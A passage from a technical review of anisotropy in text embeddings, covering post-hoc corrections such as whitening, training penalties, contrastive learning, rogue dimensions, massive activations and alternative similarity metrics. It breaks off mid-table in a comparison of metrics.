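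Converting a million 768-dimensional vectors into whitened vectors with 256 dimensions takes about 200 billion multiplications, which current hardware can do in seconds, and the language model does not have to reread any documents. The operator has to rebuild the search index and should keep the original vectors, because removing the weak directions is irreversible. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas avoid repeated conversion by fitting once on a sample of up to a million documents, then applying the same μ and matrix to all documents and later queries. This is simple to run but does not solve the problem of drift.

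A newer method needs no sample of embeddings. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026), a preprint from Renmin University of China and two partners, derives its correction from the model's output token embedding matrix. The researchers first used word frequencies to reconstruct an "average token", the hidden representation that would lead the model to predict each token at its ordinary frequency. They then split the matrix into its singular directions (like principal directions, but computed without centring the matrix), removed them one group at a time, and measured how much the scores of common tokens changed. The directions with the largest and smallest singular values affected these scores by far the most. Their correction, EmbedFilter, keeps only the directions in between, which also gives the embeddings fewer dimensions.

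新浪网's *中国人民大学AI团队揭开大语言模型的隐藏秘密* (2026), a Chinese news account of the preprint, reports that when the researchers multiplied a Llama embedding of a text about interpretability by the output matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were "the", "a" and a comma. After filtering, they included "activations" and "representations". On MTEB, a benchmark that combines similarity, classification, retrieval and other tasks, the average score rose from 46.0 to 52.6 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 53.5 to 57.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.2 to 56.1 for Mistral-7B. These gains are large, and because the filter is not fitted on documents, it does not go out of date when the collection changes. But all three models are general text generators without contrastive training for search, the kind of model for which correction has always worked best, and it is unclear from an average over such varied tasks how much of the gain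 is in retrieval.

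## The view that training should prevent anisotropy

Whitening and similar corrections adjust a model's vectors after training and leave the model itself unchanged. Some researchers think this is too late. They argue that if the training loss lets the vectors cluster together, the loss should change, because the model can then learn to use directions it would otherwise barely use.

Meyer and Buys describe penalizing crowded representations as a common strategy. Researchers who do this add a term to the ordinary language-model training objective. Others use contrastive training.

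### Penalties on the token embedding matrix

The first widely cited penalty comes from Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They studied models that use the same token embedding matrix at input and output, and found that the cosines between its rows were almost all positive. In their account, ordinary training pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction, which leaves the model less able to tell words apart. Their remedy adds the average cosine between rows to the loss:

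L = L_LM + γ · (1/N²) · Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, N is the size of the vocabulary, and γ is a weight that Gao and colleagues set to 1. The penalty pushes every pair of words apart, including synonyms. They show that the sum depends only on the total of the unit-length rows, so the roughly N² cosines don't need to be computed individually. The penalty equals γ(‖μ‖² − 1/N), where μ is the mean of those rows. It therefore acts only on the mean offset and can leave dominant directions unchanged.

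Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that the singular values of the matrix became more even. This is weaker evidence of a change in dominant directions than it seems, because they did not centre the matrix and they scaled each curve of singular values to a maximum of 1. A shorter mean vector μ lowers the largest singular value, which raises the rest of the scaled curve.

They also reported better task scores. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. For AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model, the penalty lowered perplexity on the WikiText-2 dataset from 65.8 to 64.1. For a transformer translating English into German, it raised BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with human translations, from 27.3 to 28.4.

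Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, objected that words with similar meanings should stay close. They also proved that, even with the cosine penalty, the best vector for a word that never occurs can still grow without bound in the common direction. With γ = 1, their general condition for this is roughly that the model gives the word an average probability above 4/N, where N is the vocabulary size. Since the probabilities of all words add up to 1, only about a quarter of the vocabulary can meet this condition, which makes the proof a weaker objection to the penalty than it first appears.

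Their alternative, Laplacian regularisation, reverses the approach:

L = L_LM + λ · (1/2N²) · Σ sᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

The weight sᵢⱼ is the cosine between the hidden representations from which the model predicts words i and j. The term pulls together words that occur in similar contexts but doesn't push any words apart. It can still counteract crowding, because ordinary training separates the vectors of rare words from those of more common words with similar uses, and the term draws them together. Plots of the trained vectors showed rare and common words better mixed, although Zhang and colleagues did not report an isotropy score. With λ = 1, training failed to converge. Nearly all the weights sᵢⱼ were positive, so a strong enough pull draws the whole vocabulary together.

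*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) raises the same concern about indiscriminate penalties. It reports that freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training was enough to ease the crowding of the whole embedding matrix. It therefore proposes limiting how rare tokens' vectors are updated and leaving the well-trained vectors alone. A later proposal, Coupled Adam, changes the optimiser instead of the loss.

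Spectrum control, from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, addresses the singular values directly. It writes the token embedding matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, and trains the three factors separately. Extra terms keep the columns of U and V at right angles, and the main penalty is

R = λ · Σ (σₖ − c·k^(−γ))², summed over k.

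The penalty pulls the kth singular value towards a curve that declines slowly with k. A variant uses an exponential curve. Because the matrix is not centred, the penalty can reduce both the mean offset and dominant directions. The isotropy measure I(W) rose from 0.24 to 0.63 in a language model and from 0.31 to 0.88 in a translation model. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger dataset, fell from 24.0 to 23.2, and BLEU for German to English rose from 34.0 to 35.5. The penalty made each pass through the training data take 15% to 24% longer.

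The size of such gains depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues compared their WikiText-2 results with the published scores of AWD-LSTM, as did Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues instead retrained the baseline in the same software environment as the models with penalties. The table gives test perplexities for the fine-tuned version.

| Penalty | Original comparison | Re-run in one environment |
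|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Cosine | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Laplacian | – | 64.5 |
| Spectrum control | 62.9 | – |

In the re-run, the cosine penalty's gain shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.2, and the Laplacian penalty does slightly worse than no penalty. The Laplacian penalty did better on Penn Treebank, a smaller dataset, where it lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 56.4. But for another model on that dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that just updating PyTorch, the software library, lowered perplexity by 1.2, more than either penalty did in any of their tests. Spectrum control has the strongest evidence of the three methods, since its perplexity of 62.9 is still well below the re-run baseline, though Wang and colleagues also tuned several more settings.

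Wang and colleagues also tested penalties from image generation that push all the singular values towards the largest one. Perplexity rose from 66.0 to 72.5 with one version and to 94.8 with another, while their own method, which makes the singular values decline gradually, lowered it to 63.7. They conclude that a model with a flat spectrum loses its ability to represent context. If that is right, training should aim for a moderately uneven spectrum, and a developer cannot tell from an isotropy score when to stop flattening it.

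### Syntactic smoothing

A model can also become more isotropic if the training targets change. Ordinary training treats the correct token as the only right answer, so a rare token seldom receives a useful update. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, give part of the credit to tokens with a similar grammatical role. If j is the correct token, the target probabilities are

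tⱼ = 1 − α, and tᵢ = α · s(i, j) / Σₖ s(k, j) for every other token i.

The similarity s compares how often two tokens occur as nouns, verbs and ten other parts of speech, so a rare verb receives a small update whenever another verb is the right answer. The loss has no term that pushes vectors apart, but the researchers expect rare tokens to stop clustering once they receive more of the training signal.

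In small eight-layer models trained on about 10 million tokens, the random-pair cosine, averaged over the layers, was 0.51 with ordinary training and 0.31 with the strongest version of syntactic smoothing, which starts with α = 0.8 and reduces it to 0 during training. Smoothing also reduced the model's preference for common words. When choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the ordinary model was 9.8 points more accurate if that sentence had the more common words. Smoothing with a constant α of 0.5 removed this gap almost entirely.

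The benefit for other tasks is much less clear. Plain label smoothing, an older technique that spreads the credit over all tokens regardless of grammar, lowered the cosine to 0.40 and raised accuracy on the grammatical pairs from 71.4% to 73.2%. The most isotropic model, with a cosine of 0.31, reached 72.2%. It scored 67.7% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary model. Lower anisotropy went with less bias towards common words, but past a certain point it did not improve language understanding.

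### The dispersion loss

The most developed recent penalty, proposed by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, acts on hidden representations in every layer. They use "condensation" for the tendency of a text's token vectors to point in nearly the same direction. They noticed it mainly in small models and suspected that it partly explains why large models perform better.

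To compare models, they computed the average cosine between the tokens of a text at each layer, then the rank correlation between that average and the layer's depth. A correlation near 1 means that the vectors keep getting closer in direction from layer to layer. In the GPT-2, Qwen and Bloom families, larger models had lower correlations. The correlation measures only the trend, so a model whose average cosine was 0.95 at every layer would show no condensation. The average cosine of the last few layers was also lower in larger models, but the pattern was less clear.

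Because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each, changing only the width of the feed-forward step. The wider models again showed less condensation, which is good evidence that size itself matters, at least at this small scale.

They also tracked condensation in Olmo-3-7B, using checkpoints its developers released from throughout training. Condensation was strongest at initialisation, before any training. The correlation then fell during training and eventually became negative. Ordinary training already reduced condensation in this model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the training objective produces it.

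Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one, did not reduce condensation. Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, showed about the same condensation as ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues find this unsurprising because distillation constrains the small model's predictions but not its internal vectors.

Their remedy adds the following term, with a weight of 0.1, to the language-modelling loss:

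L_disp = log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ)), summed over all i ≠ j.

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors of tokens i and j in the same text. The term falls as the angles grow, so it pushes all the token vectors in a text apart. With their setting of τ = 1, identical vectors contribute 1 to the sum, perpendicular vectors 0.61, and opposite vectors 0.37. The push therefore depends only mildly on how close two vectors already are.

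In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained four existing models for another 200 million tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. In the plots for GPT-2, cosine similarities spread out with the loss and hardly change without it. The table gives average scores on ten language-understanding tests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary further training | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
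| GPT-2 Medium | 37.8 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 |

The gains over ordinary training are small but appear in all four models, over three runs each. Condensation may contribute to small models' weaker performance, but removing it with this loss closes only about 18% of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, and about the same share of the gap between the two Qwen models.

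It is also unclear whether this loss is better than other ways of disturbing the geometry. For GPT-2, three alternative penalties each scored 35.4, as did periodically resetting the token embedding matrix. The dispersion loss scored between 35.3 and 35.6 depending on its settings, and the researchers compared those settings on the same ten tests. Its lead over the alternatives may therefore partly reflect the choice of settings. Its advantage over ordinary training is more secure, because every setting beat ordinary training's score of 35.0.

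Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the loss. Adding the loss raised the average of ten scores from 34.8 to 36.0, but four of them fell, including WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, which dropped from 58.0 to 54.5. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 7.4 points and accounts for well over half of the average gain. Several of the other scores are near chance, such as the 24.6 and 24.9 on MMLU, which has four answer options. A single pair of runs with such mixed results is weak support for adding the loss to full-scale training.

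None of these experiments measured retrieval, and there is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to it. The average cosine between the tokens of a text is roughly the squared length of the mean of their unit vectors, by the identity derived earlier. A loss that pushes the average cosine towards zero therefore shrinks the vector that average pooling would use as the text's embedding. This would remove any offset that all texts share, but could also remove some of what distinguishes one text from another.

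### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training pushes whole texts apart and also specifies which ones to keep together. A retrieval-trained model sees a batch of M queries, each with a matching document. For each query, the other M − 1 documents in the batch serve as wrong answers. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the unit-length embeddings of a query and its document, the loss for that query is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ], with j running over all M documents.

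The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right document among those in the batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in cosine affect that probability. Suppose the right document has a cosine of 0.9 and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.7. With τ = 0.05, the probability of the right document is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. Cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between a query's cosines.

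Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that the loss combines two aims. Alignment means that matching items have nearby vectors, and uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. They measure the two by

alignment = E‖x − x⁺‖² and uniformity = log E[exp(−2‖x − y‖²)],

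where x and x⁺ match and x and y are independent draws. Lower is better for both. With many wrong answers per query, and apart from a constant, the contrastive loss approaches

−E[x·x⁺]/τ + Eₓ log E_y[exp(x·y/τ)].

The first part rewards alignment and the second rewards uniformity. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A model that gives every text the same vector has perfect alignment, and one that assigns vectors at random has nearly perfect uniformity, but neither model is useful for search.

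The second part also shows why contrastive training flattens the spectrum. For modest values of x·y/τ, the logarithm of an average exponential is close to the mean of the exponent plus half its variance. The mean contributes ‖μ‖²/τ, so the loss falls as the offset shrinks. Once μ is zero, the variance contributes

(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (2τ²).

The variances λ of centred unit vectors add up to 1, and for a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With two directions, variances of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of squares of 0.82, while equal variances give 0.5. This sum is 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio, so pushing unmatched texts apart directly raises the participation ratio. The cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues includes only the ‖μ‖² term, not the sum of squares.

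A low temperature can weaken this push while a large offset remains. Suppose that in a batch of 512, every matching pair has a cosine of 1 and every other pair has 0.72, the average estimated earlier for multilingual-e5-large-instruct. With τ = 0.05, the loss is about 1.1, so training still pushes the unmatched texts apart. With τ = 0.01, the value that the developers of the E5 models used, the loss is below one billionth. The model already picks the right document with near certainty, so almost nothing pushes the offset down. Real batches contain harder cases, but this helps explain how a model can go through thorough contrastive training and still give random pairs high cosines.

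### From SimCSE to current embedding models

*SimCSE* (2021), by Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen, made contrastive training the standard method for sentence embeddings. The unsupervised version needs no labelled pairs. It passes each sentence through BERT twice with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's values each time. It treats the two slightly different vectors as a match and all other sentences in the batch as wrong answers. The supervised version uses the NLI datasets to match each sentence with one that it implies, and uses a contradicting sentence as an especially difficult wrong answer.

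On the seven sentence similarity collections described earlier, averaged BERT vectors scored 56.7, flow and whitening between 66 and 67, unsupervised SimCSE 76.3, and supervised SimCSE 81.6. (These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because the SimCSE researchers pooled the subsets of each year's test before computing correlations.) Training without labels raised the score about twice as much as correction did. Plain BERT had good alignment but poor uniformity. Flow and whitening improved uniformity but worsened alignment, whereas unsupervised SimCSE improved uniformity and largely kept the alignment. Training on labelled pairs also improved alignment.

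Developers now apply the same kind of training to much larger language models. LLM2Vec, a published recipe for this, first lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and trains the model to fill in masked tokens. It then applies contrastive training, either unsupervised, as in SimCSE, or with labelled pairs. LLM2Vec's developers released the model after each step, so others can examine how each step changes the geometry.

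Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured anisotropy in a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model, and partly in a 7-billion-parameter one, by averaging the cosines between the vectors of words sampled in context. Letting the smaller model attend in both directions made its vectors more anisotropic at every layer, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Unsupervised contrastive training then gave the lowest average cosines of all the Llama versions, as the theory predicts, but supervised contrastive training gave the highest.

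The supervised versions were still generally the best on five tests of word meaning. In most of these tests, a small classifier or regression model learned to predict a property of a word from its vector, so it could ignore an offset shared by all the vectors. One test, which is closer to search, asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In one form of this test, the classifier saw only the cosine between the word's two vectors. Either kind of contrastive training was enough for the smaller Llama to beat two BERT models on this form. The supervised version's cosines still separated same from different senses, even though their average was high.

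These results are for token vectors, while the contrastive loss acts on the pooled embedding of a text. This difference may explain another finding, that the words of a single sentence became more alike in the deeper layers of the supervised model, as one would expect if each token learns to represent the whole text. The dispersion loss pushes those same tokens apart, so two methods that both aim to spread vectors out can have opposite effects on the tokens within a sentence.

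Contrastive training on one kind of input can also lower the random-pair cosine for others. In *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts text, images, audio and video. They removed its language model, trained it contrastively on about 276,000 text examples from the NLI datasets, and put it back. The random-pair cosine fell for images, audio and video as well as for text.

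Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had already learned to represent all four in a shared space. The lower cosines alone do not show that, because training on text could have shrunk an offset common to all inputs. Their second measurement is more persuasive. In related models that handle images and text, they compared an image's nearest neighbours among other images with its caption's nearest neighbours among other captions. The two sets overlapped more after text-only training. The training had therefore changed which images counted as similar, in a way that better matched their captions.

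### Isotropy or knowledge of which texts match

Unsupervised SimCSE provides the best evidence that spreading the vectors is valuable in itself. The only matching pairs it trains on are two copies of the same sentence, so its training data contain no information about which different sentences mean the same thing. Yet it improved on plain BERT by almost 80% as much as supervised SimCSE did. Much of the improvement on similarity tests must therefore come from separating unrelated sentences while keeping each sentence's vector stable.

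But whitening also separates unrelated sentences, and it gained only half as much. The difference suggests that a model has to learn which variation to preserve, and isotropy measures don't capture that. Rudman and Eickhoff used a training penalty that can raise or lower isotropy, and found that lowering it improved results for most of the tasks and models they tried.

Training on labelled pairs affects search more directly than reducing anisotropy does. The contrastive loss falls when a query's paired document scores above the others, which is close to what MRR@10 and nDCG@10 measure. As the E5 example shows, the loss can fall substantially without any reduction in the average cosine. If a retrieval-trained model ranks well and is also more isotropic, its ranking may be due entirely to the pairs.

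In *HIL*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) take a middle position with Hybrid Isotropy Learning, an architecture that combines isotropic and anisotropic representations. They reason that isotropy makes cosines more informative, while anisotropy may help with unfamiliar data. They designed the architecture for zero-shot retrieval, which means searching collections the model was not specifically trained on. It builds on ColBERT, which keeps one vector per token, finds the best-matching document token for each query token, and adds up those similarities. Hybrid Isotropy Learning outperformed ColBERT on BEIR, a collection of zero-shot retrieval tests, and they credit the balance between isotropy and anisotropy. But combining different representations often helps retrieval for other reasons, so the improvement does not by itself show that isotropy was responsible.

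A direct test would train several retrieval models on the same pairs and negative examples, vary the strength of a loss term that spreads out the text embeddings, and compare nDCG@10 on new collections. If rankings improved as the embeddings spread out, the improvement could be attributed to isotropy. The penalty studies instead measured perplexity, translation and language understanding, and SimCSE's main evidence comes from sentence similarity.

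## The view that cosine similarity is at fault

Some researchers think that cosine similarity is at fault and that neither the model nor its vectors need fixing. In their view, the vectors represent meaning well enough, but a few very large coordinates can outweigh hundreds of others when cosine similarity is calculated.

### Cosine as a sum over coordinates

The main evidence for this view comes from Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*. They start from the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

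cos(x, y) = Σ cᵢ, where cᵢ = xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Coordinate i's contribution to the average cosine between random pairs is the average of cᵢ over many such pairs. For independent unit vectors, this equals μᵢ², where μ is the mean vector, so the contributions add up to the squared length of μ. If 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the total.

Timkey and van Schijndel ran Wikipedia text through four transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. One of the four, XLNet, dates from the time of BERT and GPT-2. The table shows each transformer's most anisotropic layer, with two sets of static word vectors for comparison.

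| Model | Layer | Random-pair cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | – | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | – | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180. The others average −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

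A coordinate can make a large average contribution to cosine similarity without affecting which pairs score highest. If it had the same value in every vector, it would raise all the cosines, and the other coordinates could still determine the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinates with the largest average contributions, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed from the last layer, the figure was 82% for GPT-2, 57% for RoBERTa, 21% for BERT and 3% for XLNet, so a single coordinate largely determined which tokens counted as similar in XLNet. With three removed, it fell to 23% for GPT-2 and 30% for RoBERTa. The published figures for three and five coordinates are identical for every transformer, so one set may be a copying error. For word2vec and GloVe, the figure stayed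 at 93% or higher even with five removed.

These rogue dimensions often respond to things that have little to do with meaning, such as full stops and the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens that each came first in their text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. Pairs of tokens from other positions averaged 0.62.

### Standardising the coordinates

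If a few coordinates drown out the rest, putting all of them on the same scale should make the cosine more informative. Standardisation, which Li and colleagues compared with BERT-flow, does this with each coordinate's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

Unlike whitening, it does not rotate the vectors or remove correlations between coordinates. It needs only 2d numbers, which can be estimated from a modest sample of text.

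Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The pairs had no context, so they represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Standardisation was the most successful of the four methods they tried, bringing the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much for subtracting a mean to correct them. After All-but-the-Top removed seven directions, the cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with the human ratings. Replacing each value by its rank among the vector's coordinates helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation.

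These results overturned the earlier conclusion that the last layers lose much of the information about word meaning as they specialise in prediction. After standardisation, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers, so the information was still there. This is good evidence that rogue dimensions mask word meaning in the raw cosines of these four models, but weaker evidence about search, because a search system compares whole texts and cannot average each one over hundreds of contexts.

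### What rogue dimensions do inside the model

A coordinate that distorts cosines might still be useful to the model. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in one layer at a time and measured how far the model's word predictions shifted. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between coordinates' influence on the cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

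Other experiments found much larger effects. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, located two coordinates of BERT, numbers 308 and 381, with unusually large parameters in the normalisation step that ends each layer. Setting these parameters to zero in all 12 layers changes just 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random coordinates raised it to 2.31. In a BERT already trained to score the sentence pairs of STS-B, disabling both coordinates lowered its score by 44 points. Disabling them before that training lowered it by only 1.6, so the model can learn to do without them. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a study of how to store large models at lower precision, reports that removing at most seven outlier coordinates raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. One likely reason the effects were smaller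 in GPT-2 and XLNet is that the coordinates were removed from the last layer, so no later layers were disrupted.

Several studies link these coordinates to word frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the coordinates' values in BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how often a token appears in the training data. For BERT's coordinate 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also does the most damage.

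In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. When the researchers kept only the outliers, most of the models predicted little besides very common tokens such as "the", "in" and the comma. Removing the outliers reduced the share of next words predicted correctly from 49.9% to 32.2% for Qwen and from 43.0% to 34.3% for Pythia, but by less than half a percentage point for OPT and Gemma. They conclude that in most models the outliers make common words more likely by default, and the other coordinates override them when the context calls for a rarer word.

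A coordinate can matter a great deal for predicting the next word but carry little information about a text's topic, and cosine similarity weights it by its size either way. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found a related bias in BERT. Compared with human judgements, cosines understate the similarity of frequent words, even after controlling for words with several meanings. Subtracting the same baseline from every score cannot correct this error, because it varies with word frequency.

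### Massive activations

Recent models also contain single values far larger than the values in BERT's outlier coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. The largest in LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In that model, massive activations occur in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A rogue dimension, by contrast, is large for most tokens. In the two Llama models that Sun and colleagues checked, none of the coordinates with massive activations were outlier coordinates.

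Setting four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero made its perplexity infinite, but setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The model evidently needs these values, but they are nearly the same for every input and so carry almost no information about the text. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Zeroing the activations raised perplexity on WikiText from 7.3 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no reliable way to predict which models depend on massive activations.

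The values appear abruptly, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one layer in each model studied. From that layer on in Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward step, and confirms this in six models from four families. Why models learn this is still under study, but *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links it to resistance against small changes to the input.

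A rough calculation shows that massive activations could make the embeddings of different texts point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a 20-token text has LLaMA2-7B's two largest values, about 2,600 and 1,500, at its first token only. Averaging over the tokens leaves 130 and 75 in those two coordinates. If the other 4,094 coordinates all had the median magnitude of 0.2, their combined length would be about 13, and any two such texts would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. This applies mainly to embeddings from the middle layers, because massive activations shrink in the last few layers, and Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layers of their eight models. Leaving the first token out of the average would avoid most of the problem.

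### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) criticise cosine similarity more radically in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study matrix factorisation, a technique for recommending films or products. The model learns a vector a for each user and a vector b for each item, and predicts the user's interest in the item from the inner product a·b. People then often use the cosine between item vectors to find similar items, although the training never involved that cosine.

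Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has vector (2, 1). The user's predicted interest is 3 for the first item and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the second by 3, while doing the opposite to every user, changes the items to (3, 0.33) and (3, −0.33) and the user to (0.67, 3). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98.

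Any invertible diagonal matrix D gives an equivalent model with user vectors Da and item vectors D⁻¹b. Whether training determines D depends on the regularisation, the extra term in the loss that discourages large values. Steck and colleagues compare two common forms. If the term applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, every D gives the same loss. In that case, when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the term applies to the user and item vectors separately, it fixes the scale and the cosines are unique, though they may not match what people mean by similarity.

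Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but do not test any. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the inner product of the final hidden representation h and a token's row w in the output matrix. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector w₀, the replacements

w → A(w − w₀) and h → (A⁻¹)ᵀh

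leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. A cancels in the inner product, and subtracting w₀ changes every token's score by the same amount, which does not affect the probabilities. Next-word prediction therefore does not determine the mean offset of the output matrix or the relative scale of its coordinates.

In many models, such a rescaling takes only a small edit. The final normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If the output matrix is separate from the input matrix, doubling one of these weights and halving the matching column of the output matrix changes the cosines between final hidden representations but not the model's predictions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that researchers should prefer measures that these transformations do not change.

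This shows that training a base model to predict text does not guarantee meaningful cosines. The cosines may still be meaningful in practice, because the optimiser and the regularisation determine one particular scaling. Averaged BERT vectors agree with human ratings to some extent, which would be surprising if their scaling were arbitrary.

The argument is much weaker for models with contrastive training. Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that if the training loss uses vectors of length 1, rescaling the coordinates changes the vectors' lengths or angles, so the scaling is no longer arbitrary. Bouhsine overlooks special arrangements of vectors that keep their length when rescaled, but the embeddings of a real collection are too varied to form one. The warning still holds for models that are trained on unnormalised inner products and whose embeddings are compared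 by cosine only afterwards. Even a well-defined cosine can be high for unrelated texts, as the E5 models show.

### Nineteen metrics on nineteen encoders

If cosine similarity is the problem, another measure should do better on the same vectors. Euclidean distance always ranks unit vectors the same way cosine does, because ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), so it is not a real alternative for them. A useful alternative has to limit the influence of large coordinates.

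*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the broadest test. It compares 19 similarity measures that have no adjustable settings on 19 encoders (models that produce text embeddings). Ten encoders had contrastive training, and nine were base models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The seven datasets cover sentence similarity (STS-B, SICK-R and STS16), paraphrase detection (Quora and PAWS) and inference (SNLI and MultiNLI), but not retrieval. For each combination of measure, encoder and dataset, Parupudi scored the sentence pairs and computed the rank correlation between the scores and the correct labels.

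The measures that did best were either rank-based or L1-type. Rank-based measures replace each vector's values with their ranks and correlate the ranks. The largest coordinate gets the highest rank no matter how large it is, so with 768 dimensions it can contribute at most about 0.4% of a perfect correlation. L1-type measures add up absolute differences, |xᵢ − yᵢ|, instead of squares or products. Manhattan distance is the plain sum, while Canberra distance first divides each difference by |xᵢ| + |yᵢ|, so no coordinate can contribute more than 1.

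Parupudi grouped the encoders by the share of total variance in their most variable coordinate, calling the nine with a share above 1% anisotropic and the other ten well-spread. The table gives cosine's average score in each group and how much the best of five rank-based and L1-type measures improved on it.

| Dataset | Cosine, anisotropic | Gain | Cosine, well-spread | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
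| STS-B | 0.479 | +0.087 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
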